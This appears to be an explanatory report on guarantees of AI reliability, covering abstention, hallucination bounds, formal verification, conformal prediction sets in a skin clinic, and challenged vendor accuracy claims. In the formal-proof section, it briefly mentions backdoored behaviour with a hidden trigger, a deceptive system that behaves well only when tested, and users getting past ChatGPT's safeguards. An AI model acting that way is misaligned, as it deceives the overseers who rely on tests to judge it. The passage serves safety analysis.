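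Suppose a lesion is a melanoma exactly when a laboratory marker exceeds some unknown level. In the training data, the highest reading from a harmless lesion is 4.1 and the lowest from a melanoma is 4.3. The learner answers "harmless" at or below 4.1 and "melanoma" at or above 4.3, and abstains in between. A new reading falls there only if it is closer to the true level than every training reading on its side. Among the n training readings and the new one, at most two can be the closest on their side, so if the cases are exchangeable, the chance of abstaining is at most 2/(n + 1). With 999 training examples, the learner never errs and abstains for at most 0.2% of patients on average.

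All of this assumes that a perfect rule exists and belongs to the class of rules the learner considers. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a melanoma with a low marker. There is a 61% chance that none of the 999 examples is such a case, and the learner will then classify every such melanoma as harmless. One mislabelled example can also eliminate the true rule, and the remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer.

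Even if the assumption holds, the learner may never answer. Suppose the rule is a straight line that separates melanomas from harmless lesions on a plot of two features, and every case lies on a circle. If all the training cases are harmless, a line can always separate a new case from them. One rule that fits the training cases then calls the new case a melanoma and another calls it harmless, so the learner abstains on every new case, however many examples it has.

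#### Arbitrary test cases

The argument that unanimous answers are right doesn't depend on where the new case comes from, so it holds even if an adversary picks the case. But the adversary could choose nothing but cases on which the learner abstains. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) accept a few errors in exchange for answering more often. Their training examples come from one distribution, but the test cases can be anything. They guarantee few errors on the test cases and few abstentions on cases from the training distribution, provided that the class of rules has a limited VC dimension, the measure of richness used above for families of groups.

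The learner has to see the whole test set, without labels, before it answers. It starts with a rule h that fits the training data. It then looks for another rule that also fits the training data but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test cases, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this on the remaining test cases until it can't find such a rule. The true rule also fits the training data, so when the search ends, the learner's remaining answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of all the test cases. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The learner abstains on few ordinary patients, because two rules that agree on all the training data seldom disagree on similar new cases.

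*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test cases requires both abstention and access to the test set. According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), the error bound is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the bound, but no finite number brings it to zero.

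### Whether language models must hallucinate

Some researchers argue that language models will always produce some plausible false statements, known as hallucinations. The two best-known arguments have very different premises.

#### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a statistical argument with four premises:

1. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source. Each contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood.
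2. The facts are arbitrary, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The training data don't show whether an unseen statement of this kind is true.
3. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the others.
4. The model is calibrated, in the sense that statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text.

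Let n be the number of facts in the training data, and m the share of them that appear exactly once. If one more fact is drawn from the same source, any of the n + 1 facts is equally likely to be the one drawn last, so the chance that the last one is new is about m. About the same share of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that aren't in its training data. Almost all such statements are false, and the model has no way to pick out the true ones, so it hallucinates at a rate of at least about m. For example, if half of all reports of what someone ate for lunch appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunch reports the model generates will be false.

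With probability at least 99% over training sets, the exact lower bound is m minus three corrections: the model's miscalibration, 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, and 7/√n. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second correction is 82 percentage points, which leaves almost nothing of the bound. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to models that receive prompts and may say "I don't know", and cut this correction to 2/364, or about half a point. Their bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 12 points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million. If 20% of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model gives a false answer at least 18% of the time.

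Developers can avoid this conclusion by giving up calibration. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not show that hallucination is inevitable. They also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate arithmetic or facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published papers. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are trained just to imitate text. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates if the database is right, but it imitates ordinary text very badly.

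"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the remaining guessing to the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. For t = 75% the deduction should be 3 points, although the paper prints 2. Abstaining when unsure is the best strategy under this scoring, but it still produces errors, because at t = 90% the model should give an answer that has a 9% chance of being wrong.

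*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. It describes the reward as a direct control over this trade-off, but Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward had little effect on the answer rate.

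#### A world built to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a logical argument, also with four premises:

1. A language model is a program that eventually gives an output for every input.
2. Every input has exactly one correct output.
3. Any other output is a hallucination. "I don't know" therefore counts as one unless it happens to be the correct output.
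4. The correct outputs may be those of any function that a program can compute.

For any list of models that a program can generate, such as all those that run within a certain kind of time limit, there is a task on which every model makes at least one error. With the models and possible inputs numbered, the correct output for input 1 is something other than what model 1 gives, the correct output for input 2 is something other than what model 2 gives, and so on. If the correct output for each input instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to that number, every model errs on infinitely many inputs.

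The proof is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. For a single model, it shows only that the model is wrong in some possible world. A model that names Paris as the capital of France is wrong in a world where the capital is Lyon. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models, arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. But that doesn't show that the true answers to people's questions differ from the answers a particular model gives.

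The argument also gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which all language models err on infinitely many inputs in a single world, but argues that these errors can still have a negligible probability. For example, a model that fails only on questions longer than a million characters can fail on infinitely many questions, but its error rate is zero if nobody asks them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that fundamental limits help guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, which is too strong if the claim relies on this argument.

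#### Questions that an abstaining system can't answer

No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a system that must answer yes or no to every such question will sometimes be wrong. A system that may abstain can avoid these errors, but Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, shows that in some subjects it must then leave unanswered some questions that have definite answers.

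Suppose a system predicts what programs print when they receive their own text as input. It must say "zero" for every program that prints 0 and stops, and "one" for every program that prints 1 and stops. For all other programs, it may abstain. Now somebody writes a program D that passes its input to the system, prints 1 if the system says "zero", and prints 0 otherwise. When D receives its own text, there are three possibilities:

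- The system says "zero", so D prints 1 and the system is wrong.
- The system says "one", so D prints 0 and the system is wrong.
- The system abstains, so D prints 0 and the system has failed to answer a question with a definite answer.

A system that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on D. If a system instead ran each program until it stopped, every definite answer it gave would be right, but it would never reply when a program runs forever.

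The same limit applies to mathematics. If the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, no program that always outputs an answer can output "yes" for every statement the axioms prove and "no" for every statement they refute. The limit doesn't apply to simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition only, where a program can settle every statement. Imamura also points out that this is a worst-case theorem and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

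### What a formal proof can promise

A mathematical proof, unlike a test, can cover every case, including those nobody has tried. Suppose an AI system controls a drug pump that delivers at most 1 mg an hour, and the patient's body removes at least 10% of the drug each hour. The body must never contain more than 10 mg. If it contains at most 10 mg now, it will contain at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 mg an hour later. A patient who starts with none therefore never exceeds the limit, whatever the AI system decides and however long the treatment lasts.

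The proof depends on the 10% figure. If a patient with damaged kidneys removes only 5% an hour, the amount can exceed 10 mg after 14 hours, even though the proof contains no mistake. The requirement may also be wrong. Perhaps 8 mg is already dangerous for this patient, or perhaps the drug has no effect below 5 mg, in which case the requirement is inadequate because it sets no minimum and even a pump that delivers nothing meets it.

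*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of advanced AI systems on guarantees of this kind. The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, as the 10% figure does for the pump. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as staying below 10 mg. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

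#### The case for proof

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. Evaluators tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a harmful behaviour that is extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building before engineers had a better theory of why bridges stand. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years.

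One of their examples overstates what testing can show. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The zero-failure upper bound is three per million miles at 95% confidence, and a car that averages one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

#### Objections

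Specifications are hard to write for systems with many uses. Engineers can define a collision or a maximum dose, but "harmful advice" has no agreed definition, and whether advice is harmful depends on what happens after somebody follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using several specifications at once, or having a model learn the meaning of terms such as "harm". If a model learns the term, the proof covers what the model learned, which may differ from what people meant.

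The proof may also contain errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques could greatly reduce this risk, but that the gap between a formal description and the real world would remain. They expected that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no such case.

The most serious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

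Making the assumptions explicit is an advantage, because auditors can then challenge them. The argument from dangerous AI systems is weaker, because such a system may predict the world well without anybody being able to check how. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable. They propose allowing for a range of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. But if the range is too wide, the only system that passes may be one that does nothing, like a classifier that always abstains.

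Accounting for uncertainty about the world model turns a claim of "never" into a claim about a rate. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof meets its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

ε must also be estimated from observations, so the limits of testing apply to the world model instead of the system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that can be formally analysed, and cites earlier work in which a learned model's error could be measured. Such a measurement could supply a value for ε, but the value would hold only under conditions like those in which it was measured.

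## How people read and use these guarantees

The clinic's 90% describes thousands of lists, but a doctor sees one list at a time. Some common misreadings come from this difference, and others concern what the method can detect or withstand:

| Misreading | Correct reading |
|---|---|
| There is a 90% chance that this list contains the true diagnosis. | About 90% of all lists contain it. The share may be higher or lower among lists like this one. |
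| The method gives a personalised measure of uncertainty. | The list depends on the patient's photograph, but the 90% is an average over patients. |
| The nonconformity score shows whether a photograph is unfamiliar. | The score measures how badly one candidate diagnosis fits the photograph, according to the model. |
| Newer methods keep their coverage when the patients change, without any assumptions. | Each method needs an assumption about the change, or the true diagnoses of new patients. |
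| Conformal prediction can only guarantee an average over everybody. | With enough cases, it can also guarantee coverage for each diagnosis or for groups named in advance. |

The ten-sided die from earlier shows why the first reading is wrong. The die method has 90% coverage, but each list contains either every diagnosis or none, so no single list has a 90% chance of being right. The misreading still appears in the research literature. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says a 95% set containing diseases B and D means that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability".

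*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* compares this to a common mistake about confidence intervals. Suppose a statistician computes a 95% interval for the average blood pressure in a city. The method captures the true average in 95% of samples, but people often take the 95% as the probability that this particular interval contains it. The paper cites Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) as evidence that even researchers misinterpret these intervals. The statistician seldom learns the true average, but the clinic makes many lists and later learns some of the true diagnoses, so it can count how often lists of a given kind contained the true diagnosis.

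In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) collected the other four misreadings from papers on medical uses. Her example of the second is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Banerji and colleagues (2023), which recommends conformal prediction as a tool for "personalized measures of uncertainty". *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, similarly describes an uncertainty bound for each individual that is useful for personalised healthcare. The mistake is easy to make because the list changes with the photograph, but a guarantee for every patient would require nearly useless lists. The commentary's aim of referring uncertain cases to a human expert is sensible, but the clinic would have to measure the error rate of its referral rule separately.

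The third misreading could lead a clinic to rely on the score to flag unsuitable images. If somebody photographs a coffee stain, the classifier still has to divide its probability among the ten diagnoses. It may give 0.97 to "mole", and the list will then look like one for an easy case. On the fourth misreading, Hullman points out that even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which she thinks assumes the least, requires the operator to choose a family of shifts in advance.

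The last misreading is to underestimate the method. Hullman found sceptical papers that called conformal prediction unreliable for subsets of patients, as if the simplest version were the only one. A clinic that believed them might abandon the method when it only needed a separate threshold for each group.

### Experiments with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The two kinds of list had similar coverage, between 92% and 98%, but the prediction sets were shorter, averaging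 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

People given prediction sets were more accurate than people given three answers on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). They also did better than people without help. On the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three answers, even though the sets contained the right answer slightly less often (91.8% against 94.4%). The sets were shorter, which made up for their slightly lower coverage. They had no consistent effect on speed.

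The model's top answer was right for 67.2% of the comments, so even people with prediction sets did worse than the model alone. The same was true of the names task, but on the objects task every group beat the model. For objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, the sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

A larger experiment had more mixed results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people to label 16 pictures each, with 1,000 possible labels. Four pictures were ordinary, and the researchers had distorted the other twelve with blur or artificial snow and frost. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten with their probabilities, or a prediction set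 with a 95% target. Everyone could search for other labels. These are some of the estimated accuracies, where "hard" means that the model gave the true label a low probability:

| Pictures | Average set size | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, with smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, with smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
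| Distorted, hard, with larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy distorted pictures, the model's top answer was always right, so the extra labels could only distract people. On the hard ones, the prediction sets contained the right label for 90% of the pictures, while the model's top ten labels contained it for 60% of the pictures with smaller sets and 20% of those with larger sets. People without help got 23.6% and 52.2% right in the last two rows. The prediction sets nearly doubled accuracy in one row and made no real difference in the other. In both rows, people shown the top answer were less accurate than people without help.

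When people with prediction sets mislabelled ordinary pictures, the right label was in the set 60% of the time. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, suggest by contrast that a plant enthusiast who can't name a plant can easily pick it out of a short list by comparing photographs. When sets for hard ordinary pictures averaged about 51 labels instead of 8, accuracy was 52.8% instead of 74.2%, though those pictures may also have been harder to recognise.

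Several differences between the two experiments could explain why prediction sets always beat a fixed list in the first but not in the second. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 possible answers, so their sets were short. The sets helped most when they had only one entry, as many did. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 labels, and some of their sets were too long to read carefully. The displays they compared with prediction sets also included the model's probabilities, while Cresswell and colleagues showed three answers without any. The clinic is closer to the first experiment because it has only ten diagnoses.

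Neither experiment tested what happens when coverage drops sharply. Coverage stayed at or above 90% on the distorted pictures that Zhang and colleagues selected, whereas it fell below 25% when the kidney-disease models described earlier were used on new data. People who trust lists with such low coverage could do much worse than people without help.

#### Making people choose from the set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict system, in which people had to choose a label from the prediction set, with a lenient one that encouraged them to do so but let them choose another label. In the study, 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about pictures, and those using the strict system were more accurate.

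*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that the strict system spares people from having to learn when to trust the set. But they are certain to be wrong whenever the set omits the right answer. Suppose doctors who are free to choose a diagnosis outside the clinic's list would correctly diagnose 36% of the patients whose lists omit the true diagnosis. With 90% coverage, forcing them to use the list lowers overall accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on account of these patients. For a net gain, it must raise their accuracy on the other patients by more than 4 points.

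Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez searched for the coverage target that gave the highest human accuracy, rather than fixing it at a conventional level such as 90%. To speed up the search, they assumed that a person who picks the right answer from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. Under this assumption, one choice gives information about many possible targets.

Their result concerns average accuracy on pictures, so it only weakly supports restricting the clinic's doctors to the lists. With a single threshold, the clinic's lists include the correct diagnosis for only 45% of patients with dark skin. Doctors who had to choose from those lists would misdiagnose at least 55% of these patients, however skilled they were.

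#### Evidence from medicine

The three experiments used everyday pictures and short texts, and the medical evidence described here doesn't include a comparable trial with doctors. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) found 14 papers on clinical uses and noted that researchers had done most of the work without input from practising clinicians. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels several experts gave the same case. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too. A doctor who spends time ruling these out may gain less from the set than its coverage suggests.

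### Reliance on answers and abstentions

Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the prediction sets contained the correct answer, known as coverage, and recorded how often participants chose an answer from the sets. On the emotion task, the stated coverage was 92%, and participants chose from the sets 92% of the time. The two rates were also close on the other tasks, while participants given a fixed list of three answers relied on their lists slightly more. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying lengths of prediction sets may help people judge when to trust a set.

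The matching percentages alone don't show good judgement. If the set is wrong for 8% of comments and a person leaves it for a random 8 comments in 100, on average it will be wrong for fewer than one of those 8. To show good judgement, researchers would have to find that people left the set mainly when it was wrong. The participants also saw the correct answer after every response, which a doctor rarely does.

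Zhang and colleagues counted how many people took every answer from the display. For the four ordinary pictures, 95% of people shown the top ten answers and 90% of those shown prediction sets did so. For the twelve distorted pictures, the shares fell to 25% and 48%. If people had relied on the displays as much as before, tripling the number of pictures would have lowered the shares only to around 86% and 73%. People were more cautious with the distorted pictures, especially when using the top-ten display, which often left out the right label.

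People shown prediction sets still overvalued them. When asked what they would pay for the same display in another round, they offered $1.78 on average, although the sets had raised their expected earnings by only $0.98. The other two groups overvalued their displays by similar amounts.

None of these experiments included a system that sometimes abstains, so their evidence about abstention is indirect. On hard distorted pictures, people without help did 7 and 11 percentage points better than people who saw the model's top answer, so withholding such answers would probably have helped. Zhang and colleagues also suggest withholding predictions for some hard, unfamiliar pictures that need large prediction sets. But people who never receive help may behave differently from doctors whose system usually answers. A doctor might read an abstention as a warning and look more closely, or might assume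 the system would have reported anything serious.

### Choosing from a list

These experiments mainly measured whether people chose the right label. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* argues that this is a poor measure of a decision. If a patient has a 27% chance of melanoma, a doctor who orders a biopsy will usually find no melanoma, but may still have decided well. The paper judges decisions by their expected loss, which depends on how likely each diagnosis is and how harmful each mistake would be.

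Suppose a missed melanoma has a loss of 100, a biopsy has a loss of 10 whatever it finds, and other mistakes cost nothing. If the probability of melanoma is p, reassuring the patient has an expected loss of 100p, so the doctor should order a biopsy when p is above 10%. Now the doctor receives the list "mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis". The list doesn't give p, and the paper describes several ways in which people might fill the gap. Applied to the clinic, three of them are:

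- Treat the listed diagnoses as equally likely. The probability of melanoma is then 33%, and the doctor orders a biopsy.
- Start from how common each diagnosis is and divide the 90% among the listed ones in proportion. If 50% of all patients have moles, 15% have keratoses and 5% have melanomas, the result is 0.9 × 5/70, or about 6%, and the doctor reassures the patient. This also makes the mistake of applying the 90% to one particular list.
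- Look up how often past patients with exactly this list had melanoma. This gives a usable probability, but ten diagnoses can form up to 1,024 different lists, and the clinic has only 999 calibration cases.

The first two doctors have the same list and the same costs but make opposite decisions. Coverage doesn't determine which decision is right, because it limits only how often the true diagnosis is missing from the list. The paper concludes that it can't specify a single best way to use prediction sets for someone who wants to minimize expected loss.

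#### Guarding against the worst case

The paper also reports a result by Kiyani and colleagues (2025) on how to use prediction sets to choose an action. For each action, the doctor finds the largest loss that any listed diagnosis could cause, then takes the action with the smallest such loss. With melanoma on the list, reassurance could lead to a loss of 100 and a biopsy to a loss of 10, so the doctor orders a biopsy. If the lists have 90% coverage, the actual loss exceeds this worst case for at most 10% of patients.

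Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants the lowest limit on loss that holds with the promised probability. The proof allows for every data distribution compatible with the coverage and applies to target miss rates of up to 50%. It settles how to use a set for that purpose, but a clinic may have a different goal. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* accepts that such caution may be reasonable for some medical decisions.

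The rule can also be not cautious enough or too cautious. Suppose the model's probabilities are calibrated and a patient has a 12% chance of melanoma. The clinic's ordinary threshold lists only diagnoses with a probability of at least 14%, so melanoma is missing. If the list contains only a mole and a keratosis, the rule recommends reassurance, even though reassurance has an expected loss of 12 and a biopsy has a loss of 10. The separate melanoma threshold described earlier adds melanoma to the list at 3% or above. For a patient with a 4% chance, the rule then recommends a biopsy, even though reassurance has an expected loss of only 4.

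#### Using calibrated probabilities instead

With calibrated probabilities, the doctor could compare the probability of melanoma with a threshold of 10%. A colleague who considers a biopsy twice as burdensome could use the same probability with a threshold of 20%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* shows that if the doctor has no information beyond what the model has, the correct probability of each diagnosis, given that information, is all a rational decision-maker needs.

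Doctors often have information the model lacks. Suppose the patient's lesion has doubled in size since last month, which a single photograph can't show. The model's 12% is an average over patients with growing and stable lesions, so it may be far too low for her. The ideal probability would account for both the photograph and the doctor's knowledge, but few clinics record that knowledge in a form a model can use.

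Full calibration also needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Approximate calibration can be good enough, because a small calibration error limits how much a person can lose on average by acting as if the probabilities were exact. But that error is hard to certify, as the first section explained. A prediction set needs far less data but leaves more of the decision to the doctor.

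#### Mistakes that can be corrected

In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), Hullman answers Ben Recht's objection that if people can correct a bad decision later, a single prediction followed by further action is nearly enough, whether or not the coverage figure is right. This works for a rash that the doctor will see again in a week, but a missed melanoma may spread before the next appointment. Hullman replies that a list of possible diagnoses may also remind a hurried doctor of a condition they would have overlooked. She says this possibility needs testing, and that extra diagnoses could also distract the doctor.

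### Wording for the clinic's users

On the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues introduced each prediction set with the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". This applies the average figure to a single set. People did well with it, but the trial compared displays rather than wordings. With the figures from the earlier examples, a more accurate text for the clinic's doctors could read:

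- With every list: "Out of 100 lists for patients like those described below, about 90 include the correct diagnosis and about 10 leave it out. This list may be more or less reliable than average."
- With a single diagnosis on the list: "When the list has only one diagnosis, it is correct for about 80 patients out of 100."
- On who counts as similar: "These figures come from 999 patients of this clinic, with photographs from its current camera. Among patients with dark skin, only about 45 lists out of 100 include the correct diagnosis."
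- When the system abstains: "The system is not confident enough to suggest a diagnosis. This does not mean that the lesion is harmless, or that it is dangerous. A dermatologist should examine it."
- On when the figures stop applying: "Do not use these figures at another branch, with a different camera or after a software update, until the clinic has checked them on new patients with confirmed diagnoses."

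The clinic should respond to the figure of 45 by setting separate thresholds, since a warning doesn't improve the lists. If the system gives single diagnoses under a certified limit, the text should also state the selective error rate, for example "no more than about 5 of every 100 diagnoses it gives are wrong".

One-entry lists have a separate figure because a reader warned, in a comment on Hullman's second article, that people will assume such lists are at least as accurate as the stated coverage. Hullman suggests that a system could sometimes withhold very short lists. But these lists helped people most in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, so stating their measured accuracy seems better than withholding them.

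All of this wording is inference. The experiments didn't compare counts out of 100 with percentages, and Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether people misread coverage as they misread confidence intervals. The evidence for the clinic's other choices varies:

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show a list of varying length instead of a fixed number of answers | Tested: better in three tasks with 10 or 20 options, mixed results with 1,000 |
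| Withhold the model's top answer on hard, unfamiliar pictures | Tested indirectly, by comparison with people who never had help |
| Let doctors choose a diagnosis outside the list | Inference from low coverage in some groups; the test on pictures favoured restriction |
| Explain abstentions, similar cases and when the figures expire | Inference |

For some claims, the clinic should say that it has no figure. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that tests whether the data support each claim about severe errors. In three medical imaging settings, the method could certify some overall claims at a 5% limit. At 1%, it could only describe the results, because there were too few severe cases to certify a claim even if the system had made no errors. The skin clinic has 50 melanoma patients in its calibration set, but it would need at least 230 to promise, with δ = 10%, that its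 lists include melanoma for 99% of patients who have it. It should show its doctors "too few cases to say" instead of the 99% figure.

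## How to state a guarantee so that an auditor can check it

An auditor can test a reliability claim only if it specifies what counts as an error, which cases it applies to and which version of the system it describes. Companies often advertise figures without these details. Researchers or regulators have challenged such claims about legal research tools, hospital summaries and a detector of AI-written text.

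### Claims that researchers and regulators challenged

LexisNexis advertised that its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, gave lawyers "linked hallucination-free legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that the company's tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" by looking up documents before it answered. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither company published evidence with these claims, and that the industry used the word "hallucination" in several senses. The LexisNexis claim is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, which would also be true of a tool that answered every question with a link to the same court ruling.

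Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They assembled 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before testing, and ran them between March and May 2024. People with legal expertise graded every answer. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined, missed the point or gave no sources. The last column below follows from the others:

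| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 | about half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often per question asked, but a lawyer who got a complete answer was more than twice as likely to be misled by Ask Practical Law AI as by Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's high rate may come partly from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and so contained more claims that could be false.

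These figures refute "hallucination-free" in the broad sense, but a law firm can't use them to predict how often it will see errors. With 202 questions, the 17% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The questions also weren't a random sample of lawyers' work, since 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. Grading adds more uncertainty. When another person regraded 48 of the answers, the two grades agreed on 41 (85.4%).

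LexisNexis told Law360, for *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that its own data suggested a much lower rate. Nobody can compare the two rates without knowing which questions LexisNexis used and what it counted as an error. The results from Magesh and colleagues also apply only to the versions they tested, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because those versions now appear to be old. A later benchmark by the testing company Vals AI doesn't provide newer figures for LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, because neither took part. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), a third company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before the results came out, saying that the test didn't suit its product. Whatever vLex's reason, a benchmark that lets companies withdraw late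 can make the remaining products look better than the market as a whole.

#### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same number written in two ways. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, and the two sides settled in 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces denied wrongdoing and the settlement was not financial.

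An auditor can calculate how many summaries reviewers would have to check to support "below 1 per 100,000" at 95% confidence. By the zero-failure bound, they would have to check about 300,000 and find no severe hallucinations. If they found one, they would need about 474,000 in total. They would also need a definition of "severe" that two reviewers would apply in the same way.

#### Workado

Workado sold a program that classifies text as human-written or AI-written. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado in 2025.

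The FTC's *Complaint* traces Workado's 98.3% figure to a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the figure came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, on which Workado had run no tests. The students had also tested the model on a mix of human and AI text that wasn't academic, and had published the results. Its best accuracy on that mix was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

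These two percentages measure different events. If they come from the same test and half of its texts were written by people, the model classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. It would then wrongly flag about 4% of human writers, whereas the coin toss to which the FTC compares it would flag half. An FTC press release also called the 53% an "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. Neither figure supports the advertised 98.3%, but the mix-up shows that a percentage is easily misread when the event it measures isn't stated.

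The FTC issued its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Under the *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", defined as objective work by qualified people, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The order sets no sample size, confidence level or margin of error. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is still developing.

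The order is more specific about records. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, the reasons for its choice of metrics, and any statistical analysis, including preliminary results. It must also document how it kept training and test data apart and why the test data suit the product's expected uses. An auditor could use this as a basic list of documents to request from any supplier.

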